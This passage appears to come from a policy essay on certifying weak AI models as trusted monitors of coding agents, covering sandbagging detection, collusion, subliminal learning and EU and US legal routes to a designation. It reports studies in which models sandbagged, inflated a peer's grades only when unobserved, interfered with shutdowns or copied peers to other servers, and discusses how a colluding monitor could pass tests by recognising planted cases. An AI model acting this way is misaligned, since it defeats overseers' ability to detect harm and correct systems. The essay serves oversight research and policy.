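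The method produced false positives in the game because the blue team had to say which models were hiding abilities. A certifier who holds the first view has an easier job because they don't need to know why a score rose. If a little training can teach a candidate to let harm through only when nobody is checking, the candidate is not safely incapable, whether it was hiding the skill or just learned it. The certifier will therefore reject some harmless models. Training raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, but the password raised it by only 13, so some of the gain from training was probably new learning.

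The certifier also has to check that the model has learned the right thing. In the noughts and crosses game, one example was enough for most models to score almost perfectly, because the opponent always played the same way and the models could repeat the winning moves. A monitor trained to stay silent in real sessions might learn to recognize planted sessions by their layout. In that case, the certifier should fix the planted sessions and repeat the test before drawing any conclusion about the model.

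A failure after training is much better evidence of inability than a failure without it, but it can still mislead. Taylor and colleagues warn that models with passwords may be easier to train out of sandbagging than models that underperform for their own reasons. A model might do well on the examples it trains on and keep hiding its ability elsewhere, as Oak did when the blue team trained it on other tests. If the certifier trains by trial and error because there is no correct example to copy, there is nothing to reward when the model never tries the right behaviour. The certifier also needs permission to train the model, which developers do not always give to outside testers.

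### Looking inside the model

If a certifier could read a model's abilities directly from its internal activity, the model's performance on tests would matter much less. Current methods are far from able to do this. In the auditing game, deception probes gave a clear and correct signal on Cedar, but the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on it. The probes failed on Oak, and the blue team had no clean way to correct for the effect of double negatives. In earlier work, UK AISI also found that probes did worse on models trained to sandbag than on models instructed to sandbag.

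Evidence from a model's internals is more useful for challenging a claim of inability than for proving one. If a probe finds that a candidate monitor represents planted and real sessions differently, the certifier has reason to suspect that the monitor can tell them apart, whatever it answers when asked. This evidence is not conclusive because, as Manek points out, a probe measures whether information is recoverable, not whether the model uses it. If the probe finds nothing, the information may be absent or the probe may have been applied in the wrong place. A model's failure on a test is similarly ambiguous, but the model would have more trouble deliberately causing a probe to find nothing.

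A developer could also try to prevent a model from recognising tests, as well as checking afterwards whether it can. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) proposes removing details of particular tests and oversight methods from the training data of potentially dangerous models. Cam admits that the case for this rests heavily on intuition and still needs experiments. A monitor would be a good model to try it on, because it needs to recognise dangerous code changes but does not need to know how a certifier constructs test cases. An auditor could then inspect the training data for such details, and the model could not influence that inspection by failing a test.

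## Can collusion between the monitor and the monitored model be ruled out?

Suppose the coding agent has deleted the login check and the monitor has scored the session as harmless. The monitor may have mistaken the check for redundant code, as the agent did, which is a shared blind spot. It may have scored the change leniently because the code was its own or resembled its own, which is favouritism. Or it may have detected the danger and deliberately failed to report it, which is *collusion*. Collusion does not require the two models to communicate.

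A monitor may fail to flag a harmful session because of shared blind spots, favouritism or collusion, and a certifier needs different evidence for each. The certifier can measure shared blind spots by comparing two models' mistakes on the same cases, and favouritism by showing a monitor the same code with and without signs that the monitor wrote it. Collusion is harder to test for because it depends on why the monitor didn't flag the session, and a colluding monitor has an incentive to flag correctly whenever a session looks like a test. A certifier can make collusion less likely but cannot rule it out with current methods.

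### Shared blind spots

Suppose the company runs two monitors on every session, and each misses 10% of harmful changes. If their misses are independent, both will miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is:

P(both miss) = (0.1 × 0.1) + ρ × (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.01 + 0.09ρ

A correlation of 0 means that the monitors' misses are independent, and 1 means that the monitors miss exactly the same changes. At 0.5, 5.5% of harmful changes get past both monitors. The second monitor has cut the company's misses by less than half, while the company hoped it would cut them to a tenth.

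The same arithmetic applies to the monitor and the agent. Suppose each misclassifies 10% of the code's necessary checks as redundant, again with a correlation of 0.5. Both are then wrong about 5.5% of the necessary checks. If the agent deletes every check it classifies as redundant, the monitor will approve 55% of the harmful deletions. If the deletions were of necessary checks chosen at random, the same monitor would miss only 10%. A certifier who tested it on deletions invented by people could therefore report a miss rate less than a fifth of the real one.

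Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a way to measure this kind of similarity. They call it Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA, and define it for multiple-choice questions:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

To find the observed agreement on a question, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products. The result is the chance that the models would give the same answer if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. They then average this over all the questions. The chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would produce:

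chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × average of 1 / (number of options − 1)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct answer. The first part covers questions that both get right, and the rest covers questions on which both happen to pick the same wrong option. Without this correction, any two accurate models would look alike because both are usually right. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, 1 means complete agreement, and a negative value means they agree less than expected by chance.

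A monitor deciding whether to flag a change has two options. In the example, independent monitors would agree on 82% of harmful changes, because both would catch 81% and both would miss 1%. With a correlation of 0.5, both catch 85.5% and both miss 5.5%, so they agree on 91%. CAPA is then (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. CAPA always equals the correlation when two monitors give yes-or-no answers and have equal miss rates.

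Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend. The data came only from multiple-choice tests, so a certifier cannot tell from them how alike two models would be when reading long session records. The team also did not establish why the mistakes converge.

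Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend with a simpler measure. They counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, where random guessing among the wrong options would give 33%. Among 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing.

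Kim and colleagues then estimated what made two models more alike. In the larger group, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to agreement, and sharing an architecture added 7.6. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement rose by 5.0 points. In the smaller group, the same rise in accuracy added 13.5 points, while sharing a developer added only 2.2. One pair of models, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. A certifier who checked only the developers' names would have counted that pair as independent, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

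Two monitors that are both wrong about the same session always agree, because there is only one wrong answer. The company needs to know how often this happens. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured it for models that judge which of two responses is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time on one dataset, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Some of this overlap may come from faulty reference answers, which would make accurate judges look wrong together. Still, choosing between two responses is closer to a monitor's work than a multiple-choice exam is, and a correlation of 0.56 is slightly higher than the one in the example.

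### Favouritism

*Self-attribution bias* is a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation implies that the model itself took it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models for it, including small ones such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-5 Nano. In one test, models wrote fixes for real software problems and rated how likely the fixes were to be correct. The model rated its fix either in the same turn in which it wrote it or in a new conversation, where the fix was presented as if a user had supplied it. The researchers checked whether each fix worked by running the software's own tests.

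The ratings were scored by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen working fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ratings give 1. The score was 0.99 when the model rated the fix in a new conversation, 0.92 when it did so one turn later, and 0.89 in the same turn. The chance of ranking a broken fix above a working one was therefore about 1% in a new conversation and 11% in the same turn. The models mostly inflated their ratings of broken fixes, which are the ones a monitor should catch. Letting them reason for longer did not reliably help.

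Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect on its ratings. A given model's average ratings usually stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale, whether the instructions named that model, another model or no one as the author. The bias appeared when the code was presented in the conversation as the model's own earlier output, and it was strongest when the model had actually written the code.

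A company can avoid most of this by having the monitor read each record in a new conversation, as the login monitor does, but not if it saves money by asking the coding agent to review its own work at the end of a session. An ordinary test might not reveal the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.99 when it used the same rating format on fixed examples it had not written. A certifier should therefore test a self-reviewing agent on work it has just done.

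A new conversation doesn't stop a monitor from favouring work that resembles its own. Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the team adjusted for their accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, but on the multiple-choice version of the test, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

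Either loyalty to the family or a shared blind spot could produce this result. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it grades will mark the wrong answer as correct, whichever model gave it. Kim and colleagues describe this process, and found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves because the two share some mistakes. To fix the problem, a certifier needs to know which explanation is right, because hiding which model wrote an answer might remove the loyalty but would not correct a shared mistake.

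### Models that protect other models

The most relevant evidence on deliberate collusion comes from *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), in which Potter and colleagues tested whether models would protect another model from being shut down. A *critic* model at a fictional company either graded a peer model's work or managed the server where the peer was stored. The critic also learned whether its past dealings with the peer had been cooperative, mixed or uncooperative. In the grading tasks, the peer's results were poor enough that an honest grade would lead to its shutdown. Nobody told the critic to protect the peer.

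All eight models tested acted to protect a peer model in at least some runs. They were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT 5.2, and the Chinese models DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7. Some inflated the peer's grade, and others interfered with the shutdown or copied the peer to another server. They did this even for uncooperative peers, but more often for cooperative ones. The highest rate for any combination of model and task was 99%, which DIGIT reported as if it were the general rate.

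Inflating a grade is very close to what a colluding monitor would do. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that some critics also graded accurately when they thought people were watching and changed the scores when they thought nobody was. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026), also in Fortune, relays the researchers' warning that such models might be reluctant to flag failures in other systems. The researchers suggested that models may have learned protectiveness from human writing or may have a general aversion to harming other agents.

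The experiment, though, gave models unusually strong reasons to protect a peer. The critic was given the peer's history, and often the information that a low grade would end the peer's existence. The login monitor reads one session at a time and has no memory of the agent that produced it. The company can also withhold information about what happens to an agent after a flag. Removing this information would probably make the monitor less likely to protect an agent, but it might still infer the consequences.

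The results also depend heavily on the set-up. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* repeated the experiment with five of the eight models and confirmed that critics protected cooperative peers more, but it did not reproduce the original rates. Its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 percentage points. When critics reasoned for longer, Gemini protected its peer more often, while GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 did so less often. One reader complained that the findings were hard to interpret without the transcripts.

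The replication team also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. Models protected the human about as much as they had the AI peer, which is evidence against the idea that AI models are loyal to each other. This is only partly reassuring for a certifier, because a monitor that avoids getting anyone dismissed would also be lenient with the coding agent, and buying the monitor from another developer would not prevent this.

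At least two of the tested models were weak enough to be candidate monitors. Claude Haiku 4.5 qualifies by size, since Anthropic already uses models of that class for some monitoring. Gemini 3 Pro qualifies because Google judged it not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness to do severe harm by scheming, yet it still protected its peers. So an inability case written for a general-purpose agent doesn't rule out peer protection in a monitor.

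The replication also tested smaller models, using Qwen3.5 models with 2 billion to 397 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Smaller models generally protected their peers more, though the trend was uneven. The smallest model often didn't look up its history with the peer until the testers added a reminder. The team suggests that small models may apply their safety training less well or be less aware that they are in a test. They may also act this way without intending to protect anyone.

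Weak models therefore do not seem to have better inclinations than strong ones. This does not refute the first view, which relies on what a weak model can't do. The Qwen results do not show that small models can reliably inflate grades only when nobody is checking.

### What a monitor can inherit

Two models may also share an aim because one acquired it from the other. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a preference through data that seems unrelated to it, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. In their experiment, as described in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), they told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything except numbers, then trained a "student" copy of the same original model on the rest. The student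 often came to favour owls too, though it had never seen the teacher's instructions.

A developer might build a small monitor by training it on the coding agent's outputs. If the agent had learned to disregard access checks, the monitor might pick up the same disposition from data that never mentions access. The agent would then skip access checks and the monitor would fail to flag it, even though the two models had never coordinated. An auditor might not detect the problem even by reading all the training data.

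Researchers disagree about how much this should worry a certifier. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that the effect is fragile and results from LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original model unchanged. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also usually weakened or vanished when they tested the student with different instructions from those used in training.

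Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison using the best learning rate for each method. They too found that training the whole model on 25,800 number sequences barely passed on the preference. The student named cats as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% when they trained only the smallest LoRA add-on. But training the whole model also passed on the preference when they used far more data. So the effect is not only a LoRA artefact, and a developer may strengthen it by training a monitor with LoRA or on a very large set of the agent's outputs.

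Choosing a monitor with a different origin usually reduces the effect. Cloud and colleagues concluded that number sequences pass on a preference only if the teacher and student share a base model, the model a developer starts from before further training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that three animal preferences did not transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction.

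Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer between different models, but it was much weaker. They trained many small students and compared each with control students that had learned from a neutral teacher. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students showed a stronger preference than any control, and the median increase among these was 35 percentage points. When the models came from different families, only 14% did, with a median increase of 2.5 points. In one of the exceptions, a student gained 61 points from a teacher of the same design that had started from different random weights and seen its training data in a different order. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) also reports that a separately trained model from the same family acquired a trait as well as one with the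 same starting point.

Ordinary text can carry preferences across model families too, even after filters have removed the obvious references. Feng and colleagues report that later researchers traced this to subtle clues in the wording, which people and AI judges can often find by reading the data. A monitor trained on an agent's written explanations might therefore pick up the agent's attitudes from such clues.

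In most of these experiments, the trait passed on was a simple preference, such as a favourite animal. A disposition to report every agent except one would be more complicated, and how well it would transfer is unclear. The experiments are a good reason to ask where a monitor's training data came from, but they do not show that a monitor would inherit a plan to collude.

### Conditions of independence

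The simplest rule is that the monitor and the agent must come from different developers. A mistake in one company's training, such as rewarding models for hiding failures, would then be less likely to affect both. The monitor's maker would also have less reason to protect the agent's reputation. But the rule does little to reduce the blind spots that frontier models share. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the errors of frontier judges from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three Gemini models.

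Using a different base model for the monitor mainly lowers the risk that it shares inherited traits with the monitored model. The certifier should check separately that the base models differ, because a company can build its monitor on another company's openly available model, so products with different names may have the same origin. Two different base models can still learn the same false belief from similar data.

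Requiring that the monitor has never trained on the agent's outputs blocks the most direct way for it to inherit the agent's aims. This requirement is hard to verify because the agent's text may have reached the monitor's training data through public websites or a third model. An auditor would need the developer's records for that data and for every model that helped produce it. Even complete records would not show what aims the monitor developed in its own training.

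The certifier could instead limit measured similarity, for example to a CAPA of no more than 0.2 on realistic harmful changes. This addresses blind spots directly and would have caught the Google and Writer pair, but it can only use cases that at least one model gets wrong. Two monitors that each miss 10% of 300 harmful cases should share about 3 misses if their errors are independent and 16 or 17 if their errors correlate at 0.5, a difference that is easy to detect. If each misses only 1%, or about three cases, they could easily share zero or two misses by chance. If a monitor catches all 300, it has no misses to compare, so the certifier would need to add harder cases until the monitor misses some.

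A company could also use a mix of unlike monitors and investigate whenever any of them raises a flag. An agent would then get away with harm only if all of them missed it. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how much variety such a group provides. Nine models from seven families answered 1,000 questions about whether one statement follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent judges to which a group is equivalent is roughly:

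effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine judges with an average error correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Even an unlimited number with the same correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the questions, but if their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The questions were partly matters of interpretation, so a group of monitors might do better on clear-cut harm, but a company could not assume that nine monitors would together miss almost nothing.

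A colluding monitor can meet all five conditions, because they concern where a model came from and which mistakes it makes, while collusion depends on its goals. Even a monitor from an unrelated developer, with no connection to the agent, might stay silent to avoid being retired or to keep another model from being shut down. Its measured similarity could also be low, since it can answer honestly whenever it recognises a test. In a mixed group, one honest monitor is enough to expose the others, but only if it understands the harm and the company believes it. For stronger assurance against collusion, the certifier needs evidence that the monitor could not choose when to stay silent, or planted cases that the monitor cannot tell from real ones.

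### The cost of a monitor that thinks differently

A weak monitor seems to offer independence as well as honesty, because its errors are less like those of a strong model, but low correlation alone doesn't make a monitor useful. Random guessing would also produce uncorrelated errors. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the errors of frontier judges and small open models had an average correlation of only 0.07, but the small models were right only 66% of the time on a task where random guessing would be right half the time.

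The study's averages allow a rough estimate of how much a second judge helps. Suppose a frontier judge is wrong on 8% of cases, and people review every case where a second judge disagrees with it. If the second judge is also a frontier model, with an error correlation of 0.56, the two disagree on about 6.5% of cases. The first judge is wrong in about half of these, so the reviews catch 40% of its mistakes. Using a small model as the second judge would catch about 55%, but it would disagree on about 35% of all cases, and seven out of eight of those disagreements would be the small model's own mistakes.

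| Second judge | Share of first judge's mistakes caught | Cases sent for review | Reviews that reveal a mistake by the first judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another frontier model | about 40% | about 6.5% | about 1 in 2 |
| A small open model | about 55% | about 35% | about 1 in 8 |

A company that reads only a tiny share of its agents' sessions could not review a third of them, so it would have to ignore most of the small model's objections and lose much of the benefit.

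On the first dataset, a majority vote of three frontier models from different providers was right on 93.3% of cases, while a vote of six frontier and five small models was right on 91.5%. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the larger group did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. The frontier models had much less of an advantage there, so the small models' different errors were more useful. A weak monitor is therefore most useful as a second reader on kinds of harm where it is nearly as accurate as the strong one. The certifier would have to compare their accuracy on each kind of harm, because a low similarity score could mean that the weak monitor notices what the strong one misses, or only that it is often wrong.

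## Which laws could carry the designation, and who would grant it

Even with all this evidence, a certifier may have no legal category for a trusted monitor. The European Union's rules for the most capable AI models do not mention one, and the leading American laws, pledges and bills do not appear to create one either. The closest provision is a reporting duty in the EU's Code of Practice, under which developers tell the regulator if they use a model to oversee other models. But a legislature could reuse parts of existing law, including a procedure for arguing that a model is less dangerous than it appears and a shorter process for models similar to one the developer already treats as safe.

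### Arguing that a model is safe under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk* (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities). According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, this category currently covers models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations), such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A company might now consider both models weak, so the threshold does not separate weak monitors from strong ones.

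The European Commission's *Article 52*, in the text as at 27 July 2026, sets out how a developer can contest the label. The developer must notify the Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. With that notice, the developer may argue that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The developer bears the burden of proof, since the Commission must reject the arguments if they are not "sufficiently substantiated" and the developer has not demonstrated the absence of systemic risk.

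A trusted designation could work the same way. Every model would start without one, and the developer would have to show that a particular version deserved it. This burden of proof would matter most where the evidence is ambiguous, as it was in the auditing game. A certifier who required a demonstration would have refused Cedar, which was sandbagging, because the testers' 25% estimate was too high to clear it. The certifier would also have refused Yew, so the company would have lost a harmless monitor.

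The Commission can also label a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, and it must publish a list of the models in the category. A regulator of monitors would need similar powers, because a developer has little reason to submit evidence against its own product. It would also need to publish a list of designated monitors, so the company with the login software could check a seller's claim.

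Article 52 would need changes for this purpose. It treats a successful argument as an exception, but a designation would be of little use if hardly any older model could earn one. It also sets no deadline for the Commission's answer, and a company that had to wait indefinitely for approval of a new monitor might keep using an unsuitable one.

### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) is a voluntary EU code that developers can follow to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

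The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025, or have completed a full risk assessment whose report the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, has received. The developer must know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards, and the Code assumes that developers know this about their own models. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

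The developer then compares the new model with the reference model, one risk at a time. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model must score no higher on any relevant lightweight benchmark, apart from negligible or harmless increases. No known difference between the models, or other reasonable grounds, may suggest a material increase in risk. The developer must leave a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information.

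The developer makes this decision itself. It must justify the decision to the AI Office but does not have to wait for approval. It can then skip independent outside testing for the risk in question, and it does not have to give outside evaluators free access to the model after release or publish a summary of its safety report.

This would appeal to a company that regularly updates its monitors, because it could have one old monitor examined thoroughly and then get later versions approved by comparison. But the benchmark condition always counts a lower score as safe, and a new monitor that scores lower on reading code may also miss more deleted login checks. A designation would need a maximum score for stealth and situational awareness and a minimum score for catching harm.

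The exemption from outside testing would also reward sandbagging, because a model that deliberately scored low would be less likely to face the independent evaluators who might expose it. Samwald and colleagues require testing methods that reduce the risk of sandbagging, but the developer's own staff could run those tests. For monitors, a low score should lead to more outside testing, since the case for trusting the monitor depends on that score being genuine.

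The cut-off date is another weak point. Gemini 2.5 Pro, already among the leading models in May 2025, could meet the first condition for a reference model by age alone. Its developer would still have to consider any other grounds for concern, but nobody would have to show that the model could not scheme. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's inability case found only weak support for that claim.

### A harmless model can be a useless monitor

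Both European procedures concern the risk that a model itself poses, not how well it guards against another model. A monitor that scored every session as harmless would pose no danger by itself and could do very well under either procedure, but it would let through every deletion of the login check.

A small monitor might not come under these rules, because the safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The monitored agent is more likely to be covered, and if it is, its developer must show that its safeguards work. Samwald and colleagues list monitoring a model's outputs as one such safeguard. The more a developer relies on a safeguard to judge a risk acceptable, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard. The developer must consider whether the safeguard works as planned, whether anything has circumvented or subverted it, and how likely its effectiveness is to change.

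These questions are much closer to what a certifier of monitors needs to ask. The Code also lists "colluding" with other AI models as a tendency that can create systemic risk. A European designation would therefore fit better among the rules for the agent's safeguards than in the procedure for removing the systemic-risk label, though it could still use Article 52's burden of proof.

### State laws and the White House accord

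California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) relies on published claims. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes the act as trusting AI companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies powers to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

A developer could use such a framework to state that it uses a certain model as a monitor because the model is too weak to scheme. It would be useful for officials to be able to examine the evidence, but the claim would still be the developer's own judgement, not a designation. The claim would also have to be specific enough to check. Ziosi lists the level of detail in these frameworks as one of the choices California faces in implementing the law. An official could test a claim that a named monitor reads every session and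 misses fewer than 2% of planted cases, but could do little with a promise of "appropriate monitoring".

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence comes closer to certifying a whole oversight system. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it on 29 September 2026. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should have internal controls on its models; a team that checks whether the controls, monitoring and detection work; an independent outside auditor or evaluator; and an independent board committee that receives the findings.

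*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have their board committees meet by the same date. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement, which describes controls that ensure models do not access technical systems "in unexpected ways". The break-in at Hugging Face was the kind of failure these controls are meant to prevent.

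An auditor hired under the accord could therefore examine a company's monitors, but a good report would have no legal effect. The accord is voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. The standards due in January are internal, so an auditor might certify that a company met a weak standard it wrote itself. According to Mascellino, President Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

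### The federal bills

As of early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

The MONITOR Act would require developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model, so the regulator could make a designated monitor a condition. But a condition that applied only at release would come too late to prevent harm during testing or internal use, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

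Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act began in July as a bill for uniform national standards, including independent audits. Hashim and colleagues describe the revised version as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. Under the revised version, an auditor would have no standard for certifying a monitor unless the regulator or an industry body wrote one.

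The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could check how a developer had trained its monitor. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which might include an agent exposing customers' accounts. That liability would give developers a strong reason to want a designation that protected them in court. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

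None of the three would override stronger state laws. A monitor with a federal designation might therefore still fail to meet a stricter rule in California.

### Developer, private auditor or regulator

| Who decides | Expertise | Access | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the model and its training best | Complete | Gains from approving its own product |
| Private auditor | Varies, with no agreed qualification | Whatever the contract allows | Wants to be paid and hired again |
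| Regulator | Has to recruit from the same small field | Whatever the law can compel | Political pressure, or a duty to promote the industry |

The developer has the best information. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that a White House official told Axios that companies have the most expertise and understand what the administration's voluntary framework requires. But a developer that wants to sell a monitor, or keep its own agents running, has a reason to read ambiguous evidence favourably. Its own decision also wouldn't give an outsider anything new to rely on.

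In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations asked Senate leaders to have the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards and to make independent audits mandatory (ARI, 2026). They argued that voluntary commitments reach only as far as companies allow. This applies to monitors in particular, since a company could decline to have its least convincing one examined.

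Private auditors could start sooner than a new regulator, but nobody has settled what makes one qualified or independent. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) notes that the White House accord defines neither term and doesn't explain how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Without a conflict-of-interest rule, a firm that helped write the monitor's instructions could also be hired later to judge how well they work. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these questions open.

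As written, the EU's Code is stricter. Its definition of an independent evaluator rules out financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, and calls for contractual safeguards and a conflict-of-interest policy. It doesn't specify whether an ordinary audit fee counts as financial dependence. A fee is presumably acceptable if the developer supplies 2% of the auditor's income, but should not be if it supplies 60%.

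Personal ties are harder to regulate because the field is so small. Curi reports that critics have singled out some evaluators, including people at METR, for their links to AI companies and to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. A lead investigator of the Hugging Face break-in is married to someone who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR responded that it takes no funding from frontier AI companies and that the appointment came after the investigation ended. Such ties don't show that a finding is wrong. A rule against evaluators with a friend or former colleague at an AI company might exclude most people able to do the work, so full disclosure and a second evaluator are more realistic safeguards.

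Access causes similar trouble. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. He also thinks an audit team needs someone to match each role in the development team. For a monitor, at least one auditor would have to be able to understand how the developer trained it, not just run planted cases. But working closely with the developer's staff can make an evaluator reluctant to criticise them. Chiodo and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards both see this danger in embedded evaluation.

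The auditor must also be able to publish. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting outside evaluators publish their findings. The company could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Krywko reports that Chiodo and Edwards objected even to this. Some secrecy is reasonable for a monitor, because publishing the planted cases would make them useless for later tests. A regulator could reconcile secrecy with publication by receiving the full report and checking every redaction, a safeguard that a private auditor working alone could not offer.

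The tester's identity may affect the result. Researchers at the nonprofit Transluce found that frontier models gave AI company employees somewhat more cautious answers than they gave other people, though the average effect was small. Whoever certifies a monitor should therefore not reveal who is running the test.

A regulator would have its own conflicts of interest, although it would not depend on the developer for access or repeat work. All three federal bills would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. A regulator with too few specialists might also approve whatever a well-prepared developer submitted.

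The best arrangement is probably for the developer to submit the evidence and bear the burden of proof, for an auditor chosen by the regulator to test that evidence, and for the regulator to grant or refuse the designation. This process would be slow and expensive, and a private certificate could be enough for a monitor that reads low-stakes work. The full process makes more sense when the monitor's failure could seriously harm people who never agreed to rely on it, such as the customers whose accounts the login check protects.

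### What a designation would do in law

A designation would have the strongest legal effect if the law required a designated monitor for deployment. For example, the law might let agents edit software that protects customer accounts only if a designated monitor reads every session. Companies would have to seek designations, and developers would compete to supply monitors. But if only one or two monitors qualified, every company would use them, and one blind spot could let the same harmful change through everywhere. The regulator would also face heavy pressure to approve more monitors, since each refusal could stop a company's agents from working. Companies might stretch an existing designation by calling a new agent a minor update of the old one.

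A *presumption of compliance* is weaker. A company that used a designated monitor as the designation required would be presumed to monitor its agents adequately, unless someone proved otherwise. A company without one could still show that its monitoring was good enough. Samwald and colleagues use the same device for a different duty, presuming that a developer has divided responsibility for risk properly if it did so in a listed way. A presumption gives companies a reason to seek designation without forcing them to. The main temptation for a company would be to do only what the designation covers, even after noticing a danger outside it.

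Third, a law could make the use of a designated monitor a defence to liability. If the agent deleted the login check and customers lost money, a company could avoid paying by showing that a designated monitor had read the session. Developers facing liability like that in the SAFE AI Act would want this defence most, but it could give them less reason to take care.

Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a harmful change that would cost customers $20 million, an expected loss of $400,000. Extra reviewers would cost $150,000 a year and halve the chance, saving customers an expected $200,000. A company liable for all of the harm would hire the reviewers. With a complete defence, it would save nothing by hiring them. Even a defence that covered half of the damages would cut its saving to $100,000, less than the reviewers cost.

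If a lawmaker made the defence conditional, for example on the company employing enough reviewers, it would protect customers only to the extent that the conditions covered everything that matters. The defence would also discourage the company from looking for faults in its monitor if finding one would end its protection. Because the evidence about monitors is so uncertain, a presumption that others can rebut seems the best place to start. It would reward companies for having a monitor examined but leave a court or regulator free to act on new evidence.

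### A specimen designation

A regulator that designated the monitor in the login example might issue something like this. All the details are invented.

> 1. Monitor. The Authority designates Monitor M, version 4.1, with the Company's filed instructions and flagging threshold.
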